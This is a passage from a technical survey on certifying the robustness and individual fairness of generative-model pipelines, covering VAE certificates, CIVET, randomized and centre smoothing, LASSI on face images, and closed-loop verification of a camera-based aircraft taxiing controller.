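An imitator can respond to a protected image by changing the encoder, since the protection may work only on the encoder it was computed for. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) retrains an encoder to give noisy images the codes of their clean originals. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) fine-tunes Stable Diffusion's VAE on 100,000 images and tests it against the protection tools PhotoGuard, Mist and Glaze.

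### Why randomness in the encoder helps

During training, the decoder has to rebuild each image from many random codes around the centre μ(x), so it learns to return similar images throughout that region. If an attack moves the centre by much less than the spread of these codes, most of the new codes still fall where the decoder reconstructs the image well.

Camuto and colleagues turned this idea into a definition. A VAE is r-robust to a change d in an input x if the reconstruction of x + d is more likely than not to lie within r of G(μ(x)), the image decoded from the original centre. The definition needs a tolerance r because almost any change to the input alters the reconstruction a little. The robustness radius R_r(x) is the largest radius such that the VAE is r-robust to every smaller change.

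To estimate the radius, let p be the probability that the unaltered image gives a reconstruction within r of G(μ(x)). If an attack moves the centre by s standard deviations, this probability can fall to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s) at worst, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It stays above one half if s is less than Φ⁻¹(p). For p = 0.95, the centre can move by up to 1.64 standard deviations.

The remaining step is to relate the movement of the centre to the change in the image. For small changes, the centre moves by at most ‖J‖·‖d‖, where J is the Jacobian of μ. The worst movement is along the dimension with the smallest spread, σ_min, which gives approximately

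R_r(x) ≥ σ_min Φ⁻¹(p) / ‖J‖.

With σ_min = 0.1, ‖J‖ = 0.5 and p = 0.95, the radius is about 0.33.

More noise increases σ_min but eventually lowers p. Once p falls below one half, the reconstruction is unreliable even without an attack. In experiments on digits, adding a constant of up to 1 to the spread increased the measured radius. Giving more weight to the KL term in training also increased the radius, by widening the spread and shrinking the Jacobian, until the reconstructions became too poor.

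The formula does not yet certify robustness to attacks of arbitrary size. It replaces μ with a linear approximation, which is exact for a ReLU encoder only within one linear piece. It also assumes that the attack leaves the spread unchanged. That was reasonable for the small VAEs that Camuto and colleagues tested, where most of the damage came from changes to the centre, but the measurements in VOID make it more doubtful for latent diffusion models. Finally, the noise protects only systems that draw a random code in use, and many decode the centre instead.

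### Certified radii from Lipschitz constants

Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, replaced the linear approximation with limits that hold everywhere. Let a, b and c be upper limits on the Lipschitz constants of the decoder, the encoder's centre and the encoder's spread. A change d moves the centre by at most b‖d‖ and the spread by at most c‖d‖. The average squared distance between a random code for x and one for x + d is therefore at most

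b²‖d‖² + (c‖d‖ + 2‖σ(x)‖)².

For two reconstructions to be more than r apart, their codes must be more than r/a apart. Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity exceeds a threshold with probability at most its average divided by that threshold. Applied to the squared distance, it gives

P( ‖G(z′) − G(z)‖ > r ) ≤ (a²/r²) [ b²‖d‖² + (c‖d‖ + 2‖σ(x)‖)² ].

A second inequality, based on the tail of the chi-squared distribution, is tighter in some cases, and the certificate uses whichever is better.

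If the spread has the same fixed value σ for all images, then c = 0 and the radius no longer depends on the image. For an allowed failure probability δ, the Markov bound gives

R ≥ (1/b) √( δ(r/a)² − 4‖σ‖² ).

The designer can choose everything in this formula before training. (The paper's formula for a varying spread has 4‖σ(x)‖ in one place where the derivation requires 4‖σ(x)‖².)

Barrett and colleagues tested digits with r = 8 and δ = 0.5. With these values and ‖σ‖ = 0.1, the certified radius is 0.22 if all the Lipschitz constants are 5, and 0.05 if they are all 10. For comparison, the latent attacks that Kos and colleagues made on digits changed the image by an average distance of 2.96, though on a different network.

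The tolerance is also large. An all-black image is only a distance of about 9 from a typical digit, so a reconstruction that moves by 8 can lose most of the digit, and the guarantee allows even larger movements half the time. With constants of 5, ten latent dimensions and a failure probability of 5%, the chi-squared inequality gives a radius of about 0.15.

The program enforces the constants by giving each of the L layers a limit of M^(1/L), which keeps the whole network's constant at or below M. It repeatedly adjusts each weight matrix until the matrix preserves lengths or shrinks them, then multiplies the matrix by the layer's limit. The network uses GroupSort instead of ReLUs because GroupSort, which sorts values within small groups, cannot increase distances.

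Useful constants lay between about 5 and 10. Reconstructions became too poor below that range, and the VAEs were about as vulnerable as ordinary ones above it. VAEs within the range resisted maximum damage attacks better on average than a standard VAE. The radii estimated from attacks were always larger than the certified ones, often much larger. A successful attack gives an upper limit on the true radius and the proof gives a lower one, so part of the gap may come from attacks that missed the worst change.

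The certificate compares two reconstructions with each other and not with the original, so here too a decoder that ignored its latent code would get a perfect result.

### Proofs that set aside unlikely codes

Gaussian codes are unbounded, and an extreme code can make almost any decoder produce nonsense, so a proof over all possible codes would usually fail. *Verification of deep probabilistic models* (Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues, 2018) proposed a weaker requirement that, for every input in a chosen set, a linear condition on the decoder's output must hold with at least a stated probability over the random code.

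Their method places a box around the likely codes. Inside the box, it finds numbers h and ν such that h + ν·z is an upper limit on how far the output violates the condition. A positive value means a possible violation. Because z is normally distributed, so is ν·z, and its tail probability has a formula. The result is

P(violation) ≤ Φ(h/‖ν‖) + P(z outside the box).

For example, if h = −3‖ν‖, the first term is 0.13%. A larger box reduces the second term but loosens the bounds inside it, so the program adjusts the box to get the best total. The experiment used a neural process, a network that predicts functions from a few known points. Its decoder had three hidden layers of 64 units each. The method had not yet been tried on images.

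Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, extended such proofs to networks with random weights and to whole sets of input distributions. Their method splits the problem by layer and penalises disagreement between neighbouring layers. Any choice of penalty functions gives a valid bound, but some give tighter bounds than others. The theory assumes that values in the network are bounded, at least with high probability. The experiments used classifiers with random weights or randomly switched-off neurons, not VAEs.

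### Certified training with a support set

Certifying a VAE against image changes adds a further difficulty because each altered image has its own distribution of codes, so even a small pixel ball produces infinitely many distributions. CIVET, the method in *Support Is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (Xu, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), covers them all with one set of codes and does not require a fixed spread or enforced Lipschitz constants.

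The aim is to find an error limit T such that, for every altered image, at least a share 1 − δ of the random reconstructions have an error of at most T. CIVET looks for a support set S that contains at least a share 1 − δ of the codes under every possible distribution. A random code then lands in S with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever altered image it came from. If the decoder's error is at most T everywhere on S, the guarantee follows, however large the error is outside S.

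Randomness now affects only the choice of S, and bounding the decoder over S is an ordinary deterministic verification problem. The whole latent space would be a valid support set, but it would give a useless error limit, so CIVET looks for a small box.

Consider one latent dimension. Interval arithmetic on the encoder shows that the centre lies between μ_lo and μ_hi and that the spread is at most σ_hi. CIVET extends this range by the same amount ζ on both sides, to [μ_lo − ζ, μ_hi + ζ]. The distribution with the smallest share inside is the one with the largest spread and its centre at either end of the original range. It is therefore enough to choose ζ so that

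Φ(ζ/σ_hi) − Φ(−(μ_hi − μ_lo + ζ)/σ_hi) ≥ 1 − δ.

The program finds ζ by binary search. For a centre between 0 and 1, a standard deviation of at most 2 and δ = 0.05, the interval is [−3.54, 4.54]. Extending the centre's range by the usual 1.96 standard deviations at each end would give [−3.92, 4.92], which is wider than necessary.

With n independent dimensions, each interval must hold a share (1 − δ)^(1/n) of the probability in its dimension. For 32 dimensions and δ = 0.05, this is 99.84%, so even without an attack each interval extends 3.16 standard deviations either side of the centre. As with VeriFlow's level sets, the proof must therefore cover very unusual codes. A corner of the box is about 18 standard deviations from the centre, while a random code is typically less than 6 away.

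### Training the encoder and decoder together

CIVET trains the network to reduce its error limit. For each training image, interval arithmetic first bounds the centre and spread over the pixel ball, which determines the support set. It then bounds the decoder's error over that set. Both steps are differentiable, so gradients can adjust the encoder to produce a smaller support set and the decoder to have less error on it.

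A very large support set would put too much emphasis on rare codes. The training loss therefore combines three boxes, which hold 65%, 80% and 95% of the probability, each weighted by the probability it adds: 0.65, 0.15 and 0.15. Training begins with the ordinary loss alone, then gradually enlarges the pixel ball.

Xu and colleagues compared the method with standard and adversarial training on handwritten digits, small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 and wireless signals. The table gives the mean squared error per pixel value for the image experiments. For each test image, a verifier based on the work of Berrada and colleagues proves an error limit that at least 95% of random reconstructions meet. The certified column gives the average of these limits over the test set.

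| Images and largest pixel change | Training | No attack | Certified limit | Latent attack | Maximum damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | Standard | 0.0023 | 0.1426 | 0.0652 | 0.0873 |
| | Adversarial | 0.0025 | 0.0648 | 0.0093 | 0.0102 |
| | CIVET | 0.0027 | 0.0089 | 0.0065 | 0.0078 |
| Digits, 0.3 | Standard | 0.0023 | 0.1884 | 0.0764 | 0.0922 |
| | Adversarial | 0.0027 | 0.0972 | 0.0154 | 0.0386 |
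| | CIVET | 0.0031 | 0.0274 | 0.0163 | 0.0261 |
| Photographs, 2/255 | Standard | 0.0041 | 0.0340 | 0.0216 | 0.0188 |
| | Adversarial | 0.0041 | 0.0167 | 0.0068 | 0.0049 |
| | CIVET | 0.0049 | 0.0055 | 0.0053 | 0.0054 |
| Photographs, 8/255 | Standard | 0.0041 | 0.2098 | 0.0562 | 0.0801 |
| | Adversarial | 0.0043 | 0.0760 | 0.0173 | 0.0093 |
| | CIVET | 0.0062 | 0.0153 | 0.0087 | 0.0124 |

An all-black image has an error of about 0.1 on handwritten digits, so the certified limits for standard training guarantee almost nothing. CIVET's limits are much lower, and the attacks show that its networks are more robust as well as easier to analyse. In all four settings, the limit proved for CIVET is below the error that the stronger attack caused on adversarially trained networks.

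CIVET also increases the error on unaltered images, by 17% for digits at the smaller pixel change and by about 50% for photographs at the larger one.

The wireless experiments used FIRE, a VAE that predicts the channel from a base station to a device so that the device does not have to keep reporting it. They used 10,000 measurements from a 10 by 7 metre space and measured performance as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where higher is better. With changes of up to 25% of the average signal amplitude, the certified ratio was −2.35 dB for standard training, so the error could be stronger than the signal. For CIVET it was 13.88 dB, which limits the error to about 4% of the signal's power. Without an attack, CIVET's ratio was 15.82 dB, below the 17.79 dB of standard training.

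These experiments also show that attacks can be an unreliable measure of robustness. For the standard FIRE network, a radio attack lowered the ratio to 5.35 dB with a limit of 15%, but only to 10.16 dB with a limit of 25%. Every change allowed at 15% is also allowed at 25%, so the attack with the larger limit missed a more damaging change.

### CIVET compared with Lipschitz training

Xu and colleagues also trained VAEs with the Lipschitz method. On photographs, CIVET's certified errors were a little over half those of the Lipschitz method, at 0.0055 against 0.0105 for the smaller pixel change and 0.0153 against 0.0267 for the larger. On digits, CIVET used a fully connected network instead of the convolutional one in the table. It did slightly better than the Lipschitz method for a pixel change of 0.1 (0.0230 against 0.0253) and slightly worse for 0.3 (0.0507 against 0.0486).

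The comparison does not use the Lipschitz formula for certification. A change of 0.1 in every pixel of a digit is an ℓ2 distance of 2.8, more than ten times the radius of 0.22 that the formula gives with constants of 5. Lipschitz training was designed for ℓ2 changes, so a test with ℓ∞ changes may put it at a disadvantage.

CIVET takes longer to train. For photographs at the larger pixel change, it took 296 minutes, compared with 73 for the Lipschitz method and 45 for standard training. Using only the 95% box cut the time to 86 minutes but raised the certified error from 0.0153 to 0.0219.

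The guarantee allows 5% of random reconstructions to exceed the limit by any amount, which matters if an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. A smaller δ lowers this percentage but enlarges the support set.

### Keeping a latent certificate in place

Both methods certify reconstructions, but their bounds on the encoder could also help a classifier's latent-space certificate hold when the input image is attacked. Suppose an attacker can change an image by at most η, and the encoder's centre has a Lipschitz constant of at most b. The code then moves by at most bη. A latent ball of radius ρ + bη around the original code contains every ball of radius ρ around an altered code, so one proof over the larger ball covers them all. With CIVET's interval bounds, the user would instead widen the box that contains all possible centres.

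The larger set may be too hard to certify. With b = 5 and η = 0.22, the extra radius is 1.1, but Hanspal and Lomuscio could not certify regions with a radius above 0.01. However, distances in different latent spaces are not strictly comparable.

For a classifier like AuditAI's, a successful proof would rule out the attack on the X-ray. If every code within bη of the original gets the label "pneumonia", no change of size η or less can move the code into a set where every code gets the label "healthy".

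## Can a classifier be certified to treat people alike when one attribute changes?

A latent segment can also express a fairness requirement. If moving along the segment changes only a person's skin tone, proving that the classifier's answer stays the same along it shows that skin tone alone does not affect the answer for that person.

This is an example of individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get the same outcome. Write φ(x, x′) = 1 if x and x′ count as similar. A classifier M is individually fair for x if

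M(x) = M(x′) for every x′ with φ(x, x′) = 1.

Group fairness instead compares statistics between groups, such as the share of men and of women who get a loan. Individual fairness does not require correct answers. A classifier that gives everyone the same answer satisfies it perfectly, so a certified share means little without the classifier's accuracy.

*Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020) certified this property for tabular data. A regulator first writes a logical formula for who counts as similar, such as people whose categorical attributes all match except race and whose numerical attributes differ by at most α. A data producer then trains an encoder to give similar people nearby codes, and uses a mixed-integer solver to find an ℓ∞ box around a person's code that contains the codes of everyone similar. Finally, a data consumer trains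 a classifier on the codes and proves that its output is constant within the box. For a rule that allows changes to both kinds of attribute, this deterministic method certified 97.6% of people in the Adult census dataset, compared with 47.5% for ordinary training, while accuracy fell from 83.3% to 81.3%. On a law school dataset it certified only 28.9%. The encoders tested had at most one hidden layer of 20 neurons.

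A photograph has no separate variable for skin tone that could be used in a formula. Pixel distance does not help either, because changing skin tone alters every pixel of the face, while photographs of two different people in the same pose and lighting may be quite close in pixel distance.

### A segment of similar faces

Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, used a generator to define similarity. Their method, LASSI, starts with Glow, a normalizing flow that gives each photograph x an exact code z. The people similar to x are the faces that Glow generates from the segment

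S(x) = {z + t·a : |t| ≤ ε},

where a is an attribute direction. In the main experiments, a is a difference between average codes, like the moustache vector, and ε = 1. The segment therefore extends by one full difference on either side of the original face. With several attributes, the latent set contains every combination z + t₁a₁ + t₂a₂ + … for which the vector of amounts t has length at most ε.

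LASSI keeps the division into regulator, producer and consumer. The regulator chooses Glow, a and ε. The producer trains a network R that turns a latent code into a representation of 512 numbers, and the consumer trains a linear classifier C on those representations.

To keep the representations of similar people close, the producer's training loss includes the largest distance between R(z) and R(z′) over all z′ on the segment. The program estimates this distance from ten random points. A second term rewards correct classification, because otherwise R could give everyone the same representation.

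Ten random points cannot guarantee that the whole segment stays close together. LASSI gets its guarantee by smoothing both R and C.

### Randomized smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes how to turn any classifier into one with a certified radius. The new classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, runs the original classifier on each copy, and returns the most common class.

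Suppose the original classifier gives class A on a share p of all noisy copies. Moving the input by a distance d moves the whole cloud of copies by d. In the worst case, the classifier's decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the movement, and the share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Class A keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which gives the radius

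R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also prove that, for two classes, no larger radius can be certified from p alone.

It is impossible to compute p exactly for a large network, so the program uses a lower bound estimated from samples. It first guesses the most common class from a small batch, then estimates that class's share from a much larger one. If about 99,100 of 100,000 copies agree, p is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence. If the lower bound is not above one half, the program abstains. Even when all 100,000 copies agree, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ, because a tiny share of copies outside the sample could still get other answers.

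The method treats the network as a black box, so it works on networks too large for exact verifiers. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of their ImageNet test images as correct within an ℓ2 pixel radius of 0.5. Each certificate took 110 seconds.

### Centre smoothing

R returns a vector, so its outputs have no majority class. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) instead computes R's outputs on noisy copies of the input and returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of them. A few extreme outputs have no effect on this centre, but they could move an average a long way.

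The proof compares two balls. The first is around the centre for the original input, with a radius r large enough that the ball contains more than half of the noisy outputs for any allowed change to the input. The second is the smallest ball that contains half of the outputs for the changed input, so its radius is at most r. The two balls' shares of the changed input's outputs add up to more than 100%, so the balls must overlap, and their centres are at most 2r apart.

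Under the randomized smoothing formula, the first ball must contain a share Φ(ε/σ) of the original outputs to guarantee that it still contains at least half of the outputs after the input moves by up to ε. LASSI uses ε = 1 and σ = 0.65, which gives 94%, plus a small allowance for sampling error. The noise changes only the amount t, so the face moves only along the attribute direction.

The resulting limit can be much larger than the true movement. Suppose R moves along a straight segment as t changes, with each end a distance c from the middle. A ball containing 94% of the outputs then has a radius of about 1.2c, and the theorem's limit is 2.4c. Kumar and Goldstein's practical algorithm only approximates the best centre and multiplies the radius by three instead of two, which gives 3.6c.

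For each photograph, LASSI uses centre smoothing to compute a limit d₁ on how far the representation moves as the input varies along the segment, and randomized smoothing to compute a radius d₂ around the representation within which the classifier's answer is constant. If d₁ < d₂, the classifier gives the same answer for every point on the segment.

Both numbers come from samples and could be wrong. Peychev and colleagues allow a failure probability of 0.01 for centre smoothing and 0.001 for randomized smoothing. The chance that at least one fails is at most the sum, 0.011, whether or not the failures are independent, so each certificate holds with at least 98.9% confidence. (The 0.01 is itself a sum in Kumar and Goldstein's experiments, with 0.005 for finding the centre and 0.005 for measuring the ball.)

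For a test set of 312 photographs, this permits about three wrong certificates on average. Peychev and colleagues looked for errors by classifying the two ends of every segment. Eight of the 150 trained models had one certified photograph whose classification changed at an end, and the rest had none. This test could have missed errors inside a segment.

### Results on faces

Most experiments used 64 × 64 pixel CelebA photographs and two tasks, detecting smiles and detecting earrings. The table compares LASSI with ordinary training and with data augmentation, which adds random faces from each segment to the training set. All three use the same Glow model and smoothing procedure. "Certified" is the share of 312 test photographs with a fairness certificate, averaged over five training runs.

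| Task | Attribute | Certified: ordinary | Certified: augmented | Certified: LASSI | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: augmented | Accuracy: LASSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | Pale skin | 0.6% | 12.2% | 98.0% | 86.3% | 85.7% | 85.9% |
| Smile | Young | 38.2% | 43.0% | 98.8% | 86.3% | 85.9% | 86.3% |
| Smile | Blond hair | 3.4% | 9.4% | 94.7% | 86.3% | 86.6% | 86.4% |
| Smile | Heavy makeup | 0.4% | 13.7% | 91.3% | 86.3% | 85.3% | 85.6% |
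| Smile | Pale, young and blond | 0.0% | 3.6% | 86.5% | 86.2% | 86.4% | 85.5% |
| Earrings | Pale skin | 24.3% | 40.4% | 98.5% | 81.3% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| Earrings | Young | 59.2% | 72.0% | 98.0% | 81.4% | 79.9% | 84.5% |
| Earrings | Blond hair | 9.2% | 30.5% | 96.2% | 81.4% | 82.2% | 84.8% |
| Earrings | Heavy makeup | 20.5% | 49.2% | 98.7% | 81.6% | 80.3% | 82.3% |

The low certified shares for ordinary training can understate how consistently those classifiers treat people. For smiles and pale skin, the ordinary classifier gave the same answer at both ends of the segment as in the middle for 78.4% of photographs, compared with 90.1% for augmentation and 99.6% for LASSI. LASSI therefore made the classifier more consistent, but most of the rise in the certified share from 0.6% to 98.0% comes from making consistency easier to prove.

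This is because the limits from centre smoothing are loose in an ordinary representation, averaging 33 for pale skin. If each of the 512 values has a variance of 1 across faces, two unrelated people are typically about 32 apart, so a limit of 33 barely narrows down where the similar faces are. The classifier would need a radius above 33. At the noise level chosen for ordinary training (σ = 10), it would have to give the same class on more than 99.9% of noisy copies to reach that radius.

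LASSI is only slightly less accurate than a classifier trained in the ordinary way on the same Glow codes. The gap is larger against ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, which reached 90.9% on smiles and 88.2% on earrings when Peychev and colleagues trained it directly on the photographs. LASSI scores about five percentage points lower on smiles and three to six lower on earrings. On the earrings task, a classifier that always answers "no" would be perfectly fair and score 78.2%.

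Certification was harder for photographs of 128 × 128 pixels. For a classifier that detects smiles, with pale skin as the attribute that changes, the certified share fell from 98.0% to 70.6%, compared with zero under ordinary training. Accuracy rose to about 90%.

A representation can also serve tasks that its producer did not know about. Peychev and colleagues trained R without labels and then trained classifiers for seven tasks, including detecting wavy hair and an open mouth. For single attributes, between 87.5% and 96.0% of photographs had a certificate. For pale skin, youth and blond hair combined, the range was 80.4% to 87.0%.

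Another experiment used FairFace, a dataset balanced by race, with a direction for "Black" and half the usual segment length. For classifying people as older or younger than 30, LASSI certified 95.0% of 343 photographs and had an accuracy of 72.0%, compared with 5.7% and 69.0% for ordinary training. With all nine age groups, LASSI certified 65.9% and had an accuracy of 41.5%.

### Does the segment change only one attribute?

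Because these directions are differences between average codes, they can also change other attributes. If the pale people in CelebA smile less often than the others, a smile detector should change its answer somewhere on the paleness segment, and training it not to makes it worse at detecting smiles.

After ordinary training, 0.6% of photographs had a certificate for pale skin when the vector was the simple difference. The share was 34.0% with a vector perpendicular to a linear classifier's boundary, and 89.0% with one designed to allow for correlations between attributes. With this last kind of vector, LASSI's advantage over the better baseline shrank to at most 9.7 percentage points. These results would be expected if the simple difference also changed the smile. However, the segments may also have differed in length, and shorter segments are easier to certify.

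Peychev and colleagues reply that LASSI accepts any attribute vector and will benefit from better ones. That is true, but it does not fix a certificate based on a poor vector. Earrings and heavy makeup, which are strongly correlated in CelebA, show the difficulty. For this pair, LASSI needed five times the usual weight on its fairness loss to reach 98.7%, and its accuracy was the lowest of the four earrings results.

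### Who decides which people are similar?

The regulator chooses the generator, but the generator's training photographs determine which faces it can produce. Peychev and colleagues acknowledge that the segment may leave out some people whom an observer would consider similar. For example, a generator trained on few photographs of dark-skinned people with red hair may not produce a convincing image of such a person, and the certificate would then not cover them.

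Peychev and colleagues could not use CelebA to measure how often this happens, because it has no photographs of the same person with different skin tones. They therefore used 3D Shapes, a collection of computer-drawn objects, each shown at 15 orientations. The classifier had to name an object's colour whatever its orientation. They biased its training set so that colour and orientation were correlated.

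A classifier trained in the ordinary way had 32.0% accuracy, received no certificates, and changed its answer with orientation for 69.3% of the 300 test objects. LASSI reached 100% accuracy and certified 81.3%. Its answer changed for one object (0.3%), and it had not certified any of that object's 15 images.

This is good evidence that certificates can carry over from generated images to true ones. But Peychev and colleagues computed the orientation vectors from the original, unbiased collection, so the test avoids the main difficulty with faces, where the vectors have to come from the same kind of photographs with correlated attributes as everything else.

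Their other safeguard is to have people inspect the generated faces, as they did when choosing ε. They also avoided attributes such as gender, which they call an unstable social construct, and "attractive", which is a judgement about the person. A similar objection applies to the direction for "Black", because it represents race as a position on a line between two averages.

Even with a perfect similarity set, a classifier could still be unfair in other ways. Ruoss and colleagues point out that a classifier can treat everyone equally badly and still satisfy individual fairness. They also warn that even a careful regulator may build unconscious bias into the similarity rule, and that the method fails if the data producer ignores the rule.

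### The smoothed model and the original

Like other smoothing certificates, LASSI's covers only the smoothed networks, so anyone who uses R and C without noise has no guarantee.

One solution is to make predictions with the smoothed version. With ordinary randomized smoothing this need not be slow, because finding the most common class takes far fewer samples than bounding its probability. Cohen and colleagues made each ImageNet prediction from 100 samples in 0.15 seconds, though the program abstained on 12% of images. LASSI also has to compute the centre of a ball, for which Peychev and colleagues used 10,000 samples. Prediction and certification together took up to six seconds per photograph.

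Smoothing may not be necessary for a single attribute. Peychev and colleagues chose it because mixed-integer solvers do not scale to large models such as Glow. But Glow's encoder returns the exact code of every face on the segment, so a verifier could start from the segment and analyse only R and C, which have two hidden layers with 3,072 neurons in total. If those neurons are ReLUs and the final normalization is a fixed scaling, ExactLine could analyse the unsmoothed model exactly and give a deterministic certificate. Peychev and colleagues do not report trying this. It would not work for several attributes at once, because the latent set would not be a line.

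### Smoothing in every latent direction

*Interpretable but Fragile?* (September 2026) adds Gaussian noise to a generator's whole latent code. It studies robustness rather than fairness, but a certified ball contains a short segment in every attribute direction, so the radii show how much attribute change this approach can cover.

The paper compares a standard ResNet-50 classifier with a concept bottleneck model. The bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people can name, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then uses them to predict the class. Both classifiers use the same pretrained network. StyleGAN generates images of 200 bird species, and BigGAN, another GAN, generates images of ten everyday classes from the RIVAL-10 dataset.

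The experiments include only generated images on which the two classifiers agree, and their shared answer is used as the correct label. The program draws 1,000 noisy codes per image and requires 95% confidence. Each figure below is an average over five random subsets of 200 bird images. Smoothed accuracy counts abstentions as errors, and the average radius includes only images that the smoothed classifier gets right.

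| Noise σ | Standard: smoothed accuracy | Radius | Bottleneck: smoothed accuracy | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96.2% | 0.023 | 97.4% | 0.022 |
| 0.05 | 88.4% | 0.075 | 84.9% | 0.067 |
| 0.10 | 81.7% | 0.103 | 77.2% | 0.092 |
| 0.30 | 62.4% | 0.126 | 57.1% | 0.118 |

The standard classifier does better at every noise level except the lowest, where the bottleneck model is slightly more accurate. Raising the noise from 0.10 to 0.30 adds little to either radius and lowers accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

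On the ten everyday classes, both classifiers have a smoothed accuracy of 100% and nearly the same radii, such as 0.246 at σ = 0.10. This result is not very informative about either classifier, because both reached the limit set by the number of samples. When all 1,000 samples agree, the program can certify a radius of at most about 2.5σ.

Gradient attacks on the latent code gave the opposite ranking for birds. At the stronger of two settings, the standard classifier was right on 8% of images and the bottleneck model on 23.5%. Smoothing raised these figures to 16.5% and 33.5%. The attack strength of 0.03 probably limits each latent number separately, because an attack of total length 0.03 should usually fail against classifiers with the radii in the table.

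The ranking also depends on the classes and the underlying network. With ten more classes similar to the original everyday ones, random latent noise at one setting changed the standard classifier's answer 9.9% of the time and the bottleneck model's 7.4% of the time. With DenseNet-161 in place of ResNet-50, the figures were 9.1% and 12.2%. The paper concludes that making a model interpretable does not by itself make it robust.

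The certificates for flipping named concepts are closer to a fairness test, because they concern whether a classifier's answer stays the same when one attribute changes from present to absent. For birds, the program could certify fewer than 0.01 flips on average for both classifiers, so almost no image had a certificate for even one flip. Some images may rightly lack a certificate, because changing a bird's features can change its species. For everyday classes, the average was about 1.8 flips when the noise flipped each concept with probability 0.1.

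Peychev and colleagues point out that a program can simply check every version of the image when the attribute is either present or absent, as with eyeglasses.

### Later work on certified fairness

*FairExpand* (2025) adapts LASSI's idea to graphs, such as social networks, where information about who is similar to whom is incomplete. It replaces the generator's segment with a neighbourhood of similar nodes that grows during training, and trains the network to map those nodes to representations within a small ball.

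*Correct-By-Construction* (2025) certifies fairness through training, so the finished classifier needs no separate verification. The method starts from a provably fair network and randomizes the sensitive features during training in a way that provably adds no bias. Fairness tests on six benchmark tasks agreed with the theory. The method randomizes recorded features, but a photograph does not record skin tone as a separate feature.

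A generative model can also serve as the classifier. *On the Correlation between Individual Fairness and Predictive Accuracy in Probabilistic Models* (Antonucci, Rossetto and Duvnjak, 2025) uses Bayesian networks, which describe how a person's features and the class occur together, and measures how robust each prediction is to changes in private features. Across fourteen datasets with fairness concerns, the more robust predictions were more likely to be correct.

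## How large are the systems that have been verified this way?

Most deterministic proofs that run through a generator cover networks smaller than Glow. Some of the most detailed are for vehicles that steer or brake using camera images. Each decision moves the vehicle and changes the next image, so a single correct decision is not enough.

### A generator in place of a camera

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies a network that steers a small aircraft along a runway at 5 metres per second, using a camera on the wing. Two numbers describe the aircraft's state, its distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. The network estimates both from the image, and a rule turns the estimates into a steering angle, φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

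Since no formula gives all the images the camera might take from a given state, Katz and colleagues trained a conditional GAN on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, each labelled with p and θ. The generator takes p, θ and two latent numbers, which account for differences such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. The generator and the steering network together form a single network with only four inputs.

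The networks are small, and each image has only 8 × 16 grey pixels, reduced from a full camera view. Most verifiers at the time required fully connected networks with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLUs, so Katz and colleagues first trained a convolutional GAN and then trained a simpler generator, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, to copy its images.

The verification divides the possible states into 128 × 128 cells, each about 17 centimetres wide and half a degree high. Every cell uses the same latent box, with both latent numbers between −0.8 and 0.8. Training used the range from −1 to 1, but codes near its edges often gave flawed images. For each cell, branch and bound with zonotopes finds the smallest and largest steering angles that any state in the cell and any latent code in the box can produce.

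These two angles and the equations of motion limit where the aircraft can be one step later. The program lists every cell that overlaps those limits as a possible next cell. It marks all cells off the runway as unsafe, then keeps marking any cell that has an unsafe cell as a possible next cell until there are no more to mark. If the aircraft starts in a cell that is still unmarked, it can never leave the runway.

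The proof succeeds for every position on the runway as long as the heading error is reasonably small. In the undecided cells on the runway, the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards, and it probably has no time to turn. A second proof starts from all positions on the runway with heading errors of up to 10 degrees. Within 16 seconds, the set of reachable cells shrinks to a small region near the centre line and then stops changing.

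In both proofs, the latent numbers can take any values in the box at every step, whatever they were before. The guarantee therefore also covers sequences in which the runway markings jump around between images, which a real camera would not produce.

### Comparing the generated images with the simulator's

Katz and colleagues also measured how well the generator covers the images it is meant to replace. For each training image, they used a verifier to search for the closest image the generator can make for the same state. A distance of 1 means one pixel changing from white to black, or all 128 pixels changing by about 0.09. The generator's recall is the share of training images that are within a chosen distance of a generated one.

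This measure showed that a second simplified generator was poor. Katz and colleagues had trained it against the GAN's discriminator instead of training it to copy the GAN's images. It drew mainly stretches of runway between the dashes, and its distances were larger than those of the generator used in the proof. For that generator, even the worst match differed only by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line.

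The test would be stronger with images not used in training. All the images come from one 200-metre stretch of a simulated runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. As a further check, they simulated the aircraft from nine starting positions, once with the simulator's images and once with generated ones, and the paths looked similar.

### Errors that build up over time

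A closed-loop proof repeats the same analysis at every step, so small losses of precision accumulate. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) identifies two sources of such losses in the method of Katz and colleagues.

First, the method bounds the steering angle separately from the state. In a simplified case, suppose the next heading error is θ + φ and the controller corrects half the error, so φ = −θ/2. If θ is between 0 and 2 degrees, the next error is between 0 and 1. But the separate ranges are [0, 2] for θ and [−1, 0] for φ, and adding them gives [−1, 2], three times as wide.

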